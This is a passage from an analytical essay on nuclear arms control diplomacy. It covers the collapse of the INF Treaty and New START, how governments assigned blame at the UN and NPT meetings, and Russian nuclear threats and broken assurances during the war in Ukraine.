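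No government followed Doyle's reasoning to that conclusion. The Marshall Islands came closest to charging a breach in 2014, when it brought claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. The United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests there. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three without ruling on whether anyone had violated Article VI, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The president's casting vote decided the British case.

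The response to the ABM exit itself therefore reached only the first level of refusal, censure of an act. New Zealand and Sweden criticized what the United States had done, but in the same statements they asked it to consult, negotiate and disarm, which are the duties of a custodian. Iran came closest to the second level when it denied that two countries should decide the treaty's fate. But it said so before Bush gave notice, and it objected to the two powers' exclusive control regardless of how either behaved. Many of America's allies did not even censure the withdrawal. The fight over the agenda in 2005 was a more damaging form of protest, yet the states that insisted on the thirteen steps were still trying to hold the United States to them.

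## The end of the INF Treaty in 2019 and of New START in 2026

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it. It had made no such accusation when it left the ABM Treaty seventeen years earlier. Russia replied that the United States was the one violating the INF Treaty, and other governments had to decide which custodian to believe, if either. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended it three years earlier, and the United States had not taken up a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits.

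### What the INF Treaty banned

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with several warheads that could strike Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by offering to negotiate while preparing to base new American missiles in Europe. Missiles this close to their targets could arrive within minutes, so leaders would have very little time to judge whether a warning was real.

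The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, went further than earlier agreements, which had only set ceilings on nuclear arms. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), it required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never possess them again. The ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. By the deadline of June 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

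Inspectors under the INF Treaty first counted each side's missiles, then watched crews blow them up, burn their stages or cut them in half. For the first three years, each country could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites. The right to inspect ended in May 2001. After that, the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence, and could take complaints to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body. So when the dispute over Russia's new missile began, no inspector had a right to examine it and no outside body could rule on it.

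### The charge, the denial and the counter-charges

The United States first formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014. It gave its fullest public account in November 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, which describes how Russia tested the 9M729 cruise missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might have looked legal, but together they gave Russia a missile that could reach banned ranges from a vehicle on land. By late 2018, he said, Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile.

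Coats also said that Russia admitted the missile existed only after Washington published the missile's Russian designation, and then insisted that its range was legal. But Ryabkov (2019), in *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's opening remarks at the briefing*, said that Russia had never hidden the missile, had not designed or tested it for a banned range, and had seen no evidence from the Americans. Washington had published its conclusions but not the tracking data behind them, so a government without its own intelligence had to take one side's word.

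In return, Ryabkov said that the United States had deployed land-based Mk 41 launchers that could fire banned cruise missiles, that the targets it used in missile defence tests were equivalent to banned ballistic missiles, and that its armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. The complaint about launchers was the most serious, because American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the Mk 41. Washington answered that the version at its missile defence site in Romania lacked the equipment to fire them.

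*Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that after the treaty ended, the US Army deployed Typhon, a ground-launched system that can fire Tomahawks and uses a variant of the Mk 41 launcher. Typhon makes Russia's worry about the Romanian site look more reasonable than it did in 2019, though it does not show that the site broke the treaty. The two main charges were still unequal, because Russia objected to what a launcher might be able to fire, while the United States objected to a missile that Russia had already tested and put into service.

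### From accusation to withdrawal

The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 without making progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. On 20 October 2018, President Donald Trump announced that he would "terminate" the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and the missiles of China, which had never been a party to it.

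On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. The same day, the NATO allies stated for the first time that Russia had violated the treaty, but they did not comment on the ultimatum. Ten days later a Russian official reportedly said that Moscow was ready to discuss mutual inspections, but three meetings between January and July 2019 produced nothing new. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own soon after. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

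### Russia's defeat at the United Nations

Russia tried to rally other states behind the treaty, as it had done over the ABM Treaty. In October 2018 it asked the General Assembly's disarmament committee to consider a draft resolution on preserving the INF Treaty. The committee refused by 55 votes to 31, with 54 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN panel rejects Russian proposal on nuclear treaty* (2018). Russia then took the draft to the full Assembly, which rejected it on 21 December by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Rejects Resolution Calling for Strengthening Russian-United States Compliance*.

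In 2001, a Russian-backed resolution on the ABM Treaty had passed by 82 votes to 5, with most of America's allies abstaining. This time, according to the Russian state news agency TASS, Japan, Turkey and the members of the European Union voted against Russia's resolution. They objected to the sponsor, and few of them can have disliked the text, which called on both countries to comply with the treaty and resume talks. The American representative called it "disingenuous" for a country in breach of a treaty to offer a resolution on saving it. TASS reported the next day that Russia's foreign ministry had accused the states that rejected the draft of "connivance" in the treaty's ruin.

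The explanations that delegates gave show a wider range of opinion than the totals do.

| State | Vote | What its delegate said about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Against | Russia was in breach and could save the treaty by dismantling the missiles |
| New Zealand | Against | The draft sidestepped issues critical to the treaty's future |
| Switzerland | Abstained | Violations had become more evident, but both parties should preserve the treaty |
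| Argentina, Peru | Abstained | The matter was for the treaty's parties to settle |
| China | In favour | It opposed any unilateral withdrawal |
| Iran | In favour | The United States was trying to leave many multilateral agreements |

Malaysia said it could not determine whether the alleged violation had happened. Most governments were in the same position, which helps explain why abstentions outnumbered the votes on either side.

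### Alliance and blame

NATO gave the clearest verdict. Its *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) said that Russia bore "sole responsibility" for the treaty's demise and that the allies fully supported the American withdrawal. Most of the allies have no nuclear weapons, and those in Europe were within range of the 9M729. The allies had a strong interest in the outcome and had probably seen more of the American intelligence than outsiders had. Their interest and the intelligence would both have pushed them towards the same conclusion, so a neutral government cannot learn much from their agreement about who was right.

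Some of them were less comfortable than the joint statement suggests. *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* (Bugos, 2019) quotes the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, lamenting that "a piece of Europe's security has been lost". Later that month, BASIC held a roundtable in The Hague with current and former Dutch officials and other experts. The report on it, *Differentiated Nuclear Responsibilities among Non-Nuclear Possessor States* (Brixey-Williams, 2020), lists the treaty's loss as a sign of "the breakdown and devaluing of arms control", without saying in that passage whose fault it was.

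The former Soviet republics that, like Russia, had inherited the treaty also split according to alignment. Belarus supported the Russian draft and Ukraine voted against it. At the NPT preparatory meeting in New York in spring 2019, Ukraine said that Russia's breach justified the American withdrawal.

Alliance with the United States does not explain every vote, however. New Zealand voted against Russia's draft, although it had condemned the American exit from the ABM Treaty, does not rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection and had joined the ban treaty earlier in 2018. Austria is outside NATO and was one of the ban treaty's leading promoters, yet its delegate, speaking for the European Union, urged Russia to demonstrate compliance. Loyalty to Washington cannot explain New Zealand's vote and only weakly explains Austria's position, so the evidence of a Russian violation seems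 to have mattered to governments like these.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, avoided the question of who had cheated. Venezuela spoke for it on the first day of the 2019 meeting. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2019), the speech did not mention the INF Treaty but urged all the nuclear-weapon states to end "the new nuclear arms race" and eliminate their arsenals. Individual members did discuss the treaty. Iran said that it was near collapse because the United States had failed to comply with it, while Malaysia asked the United States and Russia to talk and to reaffirm their commitment to arms control.

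Other accounts of the same meeting differ in emphasis. Akechi (2019), in *NPT Preparatory Committee reveals divisions among nuclear weapon states*, reported that many representatives criticised the American plan to withdraw. *NPT PrepCom 2019*, a series of daily briefs from the James Martin Center (CNS 2019), reported that almost all the delegations in the disarmament debate urged both countries to stay in the treaty and abide by it, and most also asked Russia to return to compliance. The accounts are compatible, because a government could think both that Russia had broken the treaty and that the United States was wrong to leave it.

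Both Russia and the United States drew criticism, and a government's alliances usually predicted which of the two it singled out. Very few governments went beyond criticising the act to judge the state itself. Canada came close when it called Russia's breach consistent with its "aggressive actions in neighbouring countries and beyond", and Iran did so when it condemned the "destructive doctrine" of the Trump administration. Both already regarded the state they were criticising as an adversary, so the treaty dispute probably did not change their minds.

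There is also little sign that the dispute changed what states did. Kazakhstan told the 2019 meeting that distrust between the nuclear powers was even more dangerous than distrust between them and other states. It also linked the ban treaty to declining trust and the lack of progress on disarmament. But Kazakhstan had signed that treaty in March 2018, seven months before Trump announced the withdrawal.

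### Was it responsible to leave?

Supporters of the withdrawal did not accept that it counted against the United States. Pompeo said that his country would not stay in a treaty "deliberately violated by Russia" (Dahlgren, 2019, *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty*). Poland had told the General Assembly that no treaty is sustainable when only one side respects it.

These statements rest on an argument about custodianship. An arms control treaty restrains a country only if breaking it has consequences. If Russia could build a banned missile and still count on American restraint, it would gain an advantage by cheating, and other states would learn that they could do the same. On this view, a responsible custodian must be willing to end a treaty that the other party has broken, after giving that party a fair chance to comply. The United States had raised the matter for more than five years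 before it withdrew. The law of treaties supports part of the argument, since a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, gave the main reply on the day the INF Treaty ended. In *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director*, he called the Russian violation unacceptable and the U.S. withdrawal a mistake, because leaving did not eliminate the missiles and freed Russia from any legal duty to remove them or stop building more.

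American motives were mixed, which weakens the claim that the United States withdrew simply to enforce the rules. *The End of the INF Treaty*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports that the administration also believed the treaty made it harder to deter China, which had built a large arsenal of missiles in the banned range. Within a day of the treaty's end, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he favoured placing such missiles in Asia. On 18 August the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty would have forbidden. Wanting to match China may be a good reason to leave, but that reason would have remained even if Russia had complied.

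Putin later promised not to deploy missiles that the INF Treaty had banned in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Putin proposed mutual inspections in 2020, and Washington said it was willing to discuss new limits in the weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. The invasion ended those contacts, and in August 2025 Russia dropped its moratorium on deployment, citing Typhon deployments in the Philippines and Australia.

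Withdrawing from the INF Treaty did not bring Russia back into compliance, but neither had five years of American complaints from within it. The argument for leaving supports a firm response to cheating better than it supports giving up the limit. A country can respond by withholding some of its own cooperation while keeping the treaty in force, as the United States did when Russia stopped implementing New START.

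### New START loses its inspections and then its limits

New START, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each. The two countries exchanged data regularly and inspected each other's bases. In 2021 they used the only extension the treaty allowed, which moved its expiry to 5 February 2026.

Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its bomber bases while the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits until it expired.

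The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It stopped sharing some of its own data and barred Russian inspectors, but it remained in the treaty and said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. Both countries continued to say they would observe the caps. Without inspections, Washington could not be sure of Russia's numbers, though the State Department reported no large increase above the limits.

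This is some evidence that withdrawal is not the injured party's only responsible response to a breach. The comparison with the INF Treaty is imperfect, however, because Russia had built a whole class of missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. Under New START, Russia stopped cooperating with verification but said it was keeping to the treaty's numerical limits, so the United States still got something from staying in.

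In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but no formal agreement followed. When the treaty lapsed, the two countries had reportedly reached a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). The six months ended in August 2026 without an agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported then that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides were not holding talks.

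### Two arsenals without a legal limit

In October 2019, more than six years before New START expired, Indonesia noted at the United Nations, on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, that nobody was negotiating further cuts to follow it. In May that year, non-governmental groups had told the NPT meeting that American and Russian leaders would violate Article VI if they failed to take steps such as resuming regular high-level talks. CNDP's *The INF Treaty and New START Crisis* reproduces their joint statement.

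Governments were more cautious when the treaty did expire. At the 2026 NPT review conference, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) called for urgent work on a new binding agreement and encouraged both countries to keep to the old limits in the meantime. It urged Russia to "engage meaningfully" and called on China to take part, but made no similar appeal to the United States by name. There were grounds for pressing Russia harder, since it had suspended the treaty and was fighting a war in Europe. But Russia had also publicly offered to keep to the limits, and the United States had not accepted. A government judging only by conduct on New START would have appealed to the United States as well.

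New Zealand's delegate, John Borrie, said that a long era of American and Russian arms control appeared to have ended "with nothing to succeed it". He said that all five nuclear-weapon states should make progress on dialogue and confidence-building, not least "to substantiate their claims to being 'responsible'". He went further than censuring a particular act, because he implied that all five had yet to earn the title of responsible custodian. But he did not deny them the role, since he was still telling them how to earn it.

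China, which American and European officials wanted to bring into a future agreement, presented itself as a supporter of New START. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that China had backed calls by "many countries" for follow-on arrangements to the treaty. This position required little of Beijing, because arrangements between Washington and Moscow would not limit Chinese weapons.

Each side kept blaming the other. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, attributed the treaty's end to Washington's position, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

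On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They pledged a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, that Beijing had avoided committing to a negotiation it considered unfair.

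The summit may have done more for Russia's standing than for arms control. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status". Russia had neither restored inspections nor accepted a new limit, so if Eyal is right, a custodian that many governments distrust can regain some standing when other great powers treat it as an equal.

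## Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine

On 3 January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. They called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their foremost responsibilities, and affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (*Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States*, Beijing Review, 2022). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on that sentence in 1985. Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, welcomed the joint statement as the first time all five had affirmed it together.

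The leaders also said that nuclear weapons, as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. This statement made the stewardship claim unusually plainly, but the duty to avoid war covered only war between nuclear-weapon states, and Ukraine was not one of them.

### The threats from 2022 to 2026

Announcing the invasion on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned anyone who interfered of "consequences you have never seen". Lewis (2022), in *How likely is the use of nuclear weapons by Russia?*, notes that listeners took this as a threat to use nuclear weapons against NATO countries. Three days later Putin ordered Russia's deterrence forces, which include its nuclear forces, into a "special combat duty regime". TASS reported that he cited aggressive statements by leading NATO countries as his reason and also complained of unfriendly economic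 actions. It was unclear what the order changed in practice, and DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022) mentioned doubts the same day. The United States did not raise its own alert level.

Russia's nuclear threats rose and fell over the course of the war. In *Nuclear rhetoric and escalation management in Russia's war against Ukraine*, a chronology for a German research institute, Horovitz and Stolze (2023) call February 2022 the high point of threat-making. They describe "fading momentum" in April and a retreat to the official doctrine in May.

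The most dangerous period came that autumn, when Ukrainian counteroffensives were driving Russian troops back around Kharkiv and Kherson. On 21 September Putin said Russia would use all the weapons it had to defend its territorial integrity, and that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, although Ukrainian troops still held parts of them. This extended his nuclear threat to land that Russia had just seized or was still trying to seize.

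American officials took the threats seriously. *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023) quotes President Joe Biden as saying in October that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) reports that US intelligence put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use that autumn at "fifty percent or higher". Russian officials also accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) refuted the charge, but Washington feared that Russia would use it as a pretext, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*. On 27 October Putin said that Russia saw no political or military point in a nuclear strike on Ukraine.

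Russia also sent more lasting signals. In June 2022 Putin discussed with the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, how to adapt Belarusian aircraft to carry Russian nuclear bombs. In March 2023 he announced that Russia would station shorter-range nuclear weapons in Belarus. By July American intelligence officials saw no reason to doubt that Russia had moved some there, according to the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *Three Issues Confronting the Non-Proliferation/Disarmament Regime* (2023). The deployment put Russian nuclear weapons in another country for the first time since the 1990s.

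In November 2024 Russia published a new nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the Russian state. The new one lowered the threshold to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allowed a nuclear response if Russia had reliable information that a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones was crossing its border. It treated an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, which closely fits Ukraine and its Western suppliers. Putin approved the text two days after news broke that Biden had let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia. The European Union has pointed out that the new doctrine also dropped compliance with arms control obligations from the principles of Russian deterrence.

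These thresholds did not work as written. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack bombers from Russia's strategic nuclear force, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. In *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, Desyatnikov (2026) argues that the threats had constrained Western military support under Biden but had lost much of their effect by late October 2025. Russia has also used nuclear-capable missiles to deliver conventional warheads. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), photographs of debris in Ukraine confirmed in early 2026 that one of them was the 9M729, the missile at the centre of the INF Treaty dispute.

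In late 2026, Russian leaders both spoke against nuclear war and raised the possibility of a Russian nuclear strike. On 1 October Putin said that retaliation and counter-retaliation lead to "a fatal point of no return" and that nobody must ever use weapons of mass destruction, as The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026) reported. On 19 November, at the summit in Shenzhen, he joined Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in reaffirming that a nuclear war must never be fought. Four days later Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, according to *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026). Medvedev added that Moscow had not yet seen a direct need for one, a caveat that the Institute for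 the Study of War, an American research group, noted in its assessment that day.

The items on this list are not equally grave. *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) offers a framework for telling serious threats from noise. According to the newsletter article *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, Perkovich found only one urgent threat in the war, that of September and October 2022. But a custodian's reputation also depends on its less dangerous conduct. Medvedev's articles may not bring nuclear war much closer, but they make it harder for Russia to say that it treats these weapons with the "utmost restraint" that William Walker's standard requires.

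### What Ukraine had given up

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It agreed to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances.

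Russia had a more direct duty as a custodian towards Ukraine than towards almost any other country, because it took physical custody of the weapons Ukraine gave up. It broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders in 2014, when it annexed Crimea, and again in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* says that Moscow "simply swept its 1994 commitments aside".

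Russian officials have argued that Russia's only obligation under the Budapest Memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and that it has met this obligation. The text does not support this reading, because Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. A better objection is that Ukraine never had a working deterrent to trade. Moscow controlled the launch systems, and Ukraine would have needed time, money and considerable tolerance from other countries to build its own. The memorandum also offered assurances rather than a military guarantee, so the United States and Britain had not promised to fight for Ukraine.

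Still, other non-nuclear-weapon states had reason to worry about what such assurances are worth. In 1995, shortly before the NPT was extended indefinitely, Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty. It made an exception for a state that attacks Russia or its forces "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State". The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy observes that Ukraine is fighting Russian troops with American, British and French supplies, so the promise as worded does not adequately protect it. A country that keeps its non-nuclear pledge can thus lose this protection if one custodian invades it and it accepts help from others. The United States, Britain and France gave similar assurances in 1995. Of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, only China promised unconditionally not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against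 such states.

At the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, Bulgaria's delegate stressed that Russia was a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT when it violated the Budapest commitments and invaded its neighbour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 12th plenary meeting* (2025). Ukraine told the same meeting that nuclear threats like Russia's erode the core balance of the treaty. In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky had said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, though he soon added that it was not seeking the weapons.

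Belarus had also given up Soviet warheads in return for assurances at Budapest. In 2026, the European Union cited Belarus's promise to eliminate all nuclear weapons from its territory when asking Belarus and Russia to reverse the new deployment.

### Who named Russia

The first broad condemnation named Russia. On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions including China and India, to deplore the invasion and condemn Putin's decision to raise the readiness of his nuclear forces. Later responses differed in whom they blamed.

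| Response | Did it name Russia over nuclear threats? | Did Russia accept it? | Would it also condemn NATO's nuclear deterrence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban treaty members, June 2022 | No | No | Yes, explicitly |
| G20, November 2022 | No | Yes | Yes, if read literally |
| Western allies, 2022 onwards | Yes | No | No |

The members of the ban treaty, also known as the TPNW, met for the first time from 21 to 23 June 2022, in Vienna. Their *Draft Vienna Declaration of the 1st Meeting of States Parties* (2022) condemns "any and all nuclear threats", explicit or implicit and whatever the circumstances. It calls nuclear deterrence a fallacy because deterrence relies on the threat of actual use. It also objects that neither the nuclear-armed states nor the allies that depend on their weapons are taking serious steps to rely less on them.

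Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, report a fierce argument behind the scenes about whether to name Russia. Many European observers wanted a strong condemnation of the invasion and especially of Putin's nuclear threats. Ireland, a treaty member, agreed, saying that states could not "shy away from calling out those who threaten the use of nuclear weapons". Most members, however, did not mention Russian aggression. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban States Solidify 2017 Treaty* reports instead that dozens of members strongly condemned Putin's threats in their national statements. Both accounts could be roughly right, since the treaty had 66 members and about two dozen would still be a minority.

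Many members saw the Russian threats as one more episode in a long history of misbehaviour by nuclear-armed states, according to Gibbons and Herzog. A conference working paper listed other episodes, including the threats the United States and North Korea exchanged in 2017 and a Pakistani reference in 2019 to possible nuclear war with India. Singling out Russia might have implied that the other eight nuclear-armed states were behaving acceptably.

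That reason is coherent, but it was probably not the only one. South Africa, Kazakhstan, Cuba and Vietnam all belonged to the ban treaty and had abstained in March on the resolution that did name Russia. They had various reasons to avoid a quarrel with Moscow, and they could avoid one by condemning all nuclear threats without naming Russia. Ireland's position also shows that a government could reject all nuclear weapons and still name the country making the threats.

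The G20, whose members include Russia and five other nuclear-armed states, declared in Bali on 16 November 2022 that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". The declaration also recorded that most members strongly condemned the war and that there were other views. The sentence on nuclear weapons named no country, so Russia could accept it, and Russia did not consider that it had made any threats.

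Taken literally, the sentence rules out the policy of every nuclear-armed state that agreed to it, because deterrence works by threatening to use the weapons. None of them changed its doctrine as a result. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy cites the sentence in arguing that all nuclear threats are illegal. Its argument is that nuclear weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, that using them would therefore break the law of war, and that threatening an unlawful act is itself unlawful, even in self-defense. The nuclear-armed governments do not accept the first claim. The Bali text, which Russia also endorsed on paper, is better evidence of a political taboo than of a new legal rule.

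Western governments criticized Russia by name from the start. On the day of the alert order, NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, called Putin's behaviour irresponsible. The European Union was still using the word in April 2026, when it described Russia's threats as "irresponsible, provocative, dangerous and escalatory". Most EU members rely on American nuclear weapons, and France has its own, so condemning every nuclear threat would have undermined their own defence. To criticize Russia, they needed to distinguish responsible from irresponsible deterrence.

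The same division appeared three years later at the UN committee where Bulgaria spoke. Canada said that Russia's continued reliance on nuclear threats undermined global security. Togo and Uruguay did not single out Russia. Togo said that doctrines of nuclear deterrence were contrary to the letter and spirit of the NPT, and Uruguay called on the states with nuclear weapons to assume their responsibilities and disarm.

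### The failed review conference of 2022

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022 and stayed. Ukrainian Prism's *Nuclear Blackmail of the Russian Federation* (2024) describes the occupation as the first time an army had turned civilian nuclear facilities into military targets and troop bases, and reports that Ukraine calls it nuclear terrorism. The seizure directly concerned the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy, because Russia, one of the treaty's three depositaries, was holding another member's inspected plant by force.

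The NPT parties met in New York for four weeks that August. Their draft final document expressed grave concern about military activity at or near Ukraine's nuclear plants, Zaporizhzhia in particular, and regret that the Ukrainian authorities had lost control of such places. It also stressed the importance of Ukrainian control. The drafters avoided naming Russia as the occupier. On the last day, 26 August, Russia refused to join the consensus, and the conference ended without an agreed document. The Russian delegate, Igor Vishnevetsky, said the text lacked balance and some paragraphs were blatantly political. He also said other delegations had objections, but no other government blocked the document.

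Russia alone blocked agreement at the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to avoid even indirect criticism of its own conduct. More than fifty countries responded with a joint statement supporting Ukraine and deploring Russia's nuclear rhetoric. The cause of failure was much clearer than at the 2005 conference, where several disputes could each have prevented agreement.

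How much the conference lost is less clear, because the draft contained no deadline for disarmament and few new commitments by the nuclear-weapon states. Many non-nuclear-weapon states were obviously disappointed with it but had been prepared to accept it. Russia's refusal drew attention away from how little the other four nuclear-weapon states had offered. A state concerned mainly with disarmament under Article VI could reasonably blame all five for the weak text, as well as Russia for the conference's collapse.

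### Russia's step back from the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear test explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000, but on 2 November 2023 Putin signed a law revoking the ratification. Russia argued that this merely matched the position of the United States, which signed in 1996 but never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

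Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, called Russia's decision to withdraw its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a significant step in the wrong direction. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force, called it deeply regrettable. The European Union has accurately described it as "unprecedented", since no other state had withdrawn its ratification. In 2025 Slovenia and Bulgaria asked Russia to ratify the treaty again.

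Russia's argument has some force. It is awkward for the United States to criticize another country for taking the same legal position, and China has not ratified the test ban either. But Russia's reversal was still harmful, because the promises made at the 2000 NPT review conference included bringing the test ban into force, and Russia went from keeping that promise to breaking it.

The American position became more awkward in 2025, when Trump told the Pentagon to resume testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with Russia and China. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that a senior State Department official has since declined to rule out a full-scale underground test, which would be the first by the United States since 1992. The European Union's 2026 statement named Russia for revoking its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty,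 but expressed concern about "statements of the resumption on nuclear testing" without saying who had made them.

### Russia's defence

On 24 June 2022, the day after the Vienna meeting ended, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson, Maria Zakharova, rejected the meeting's criticism. She said that Russia had never made any nuclear threats and that its approach rested "solely on the logic of deterrence". *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* (Rosa Hernández and Kimball, 2022) quotes her as saying that NATO was "dangerously balancing" on the edge of a direct armed conflict with Russia.

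The claim that Russia made no threats is not credible, because deterrence consists of conditional threats. But the comparison with NATO is a problem for Russia's Western critics. NATO also tells its adversaries that certain attacks could bring a nuclear response, and three of its members have said publicly that they keep nuclear weapons for that purpose. Russia can also say that it met the first responsibility in the January 2022 statement, avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states, since none has gone to war directly with another over Ukraine.

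According to a review by the Arms Control Association, Russia made nuclear threats to deter NATO from entering the war and to limit the quantity, quality and use of the weapons that NATO countries sent to Ukraine. The first aim resembles ordinary deterrence, but the second was to make it easier to defeat a country that Russia had invaded. In January 2022, Russia and the other four nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had said that nuclear weapons should deter aggression, but Russia was using its weapons to protect its own aggression against Ukraine.

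Even the first aim, deterring NATO intervention, looks less defensive because NATO would have been helping the victim of an attack. This is why the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy says that the Russian threats are illegal first because they help enable an illegal war. It then argues that threats made in self-defence are illegal too. NATO governments reject that conclusion, so they can agree with the committee about Russia only on the first ground.

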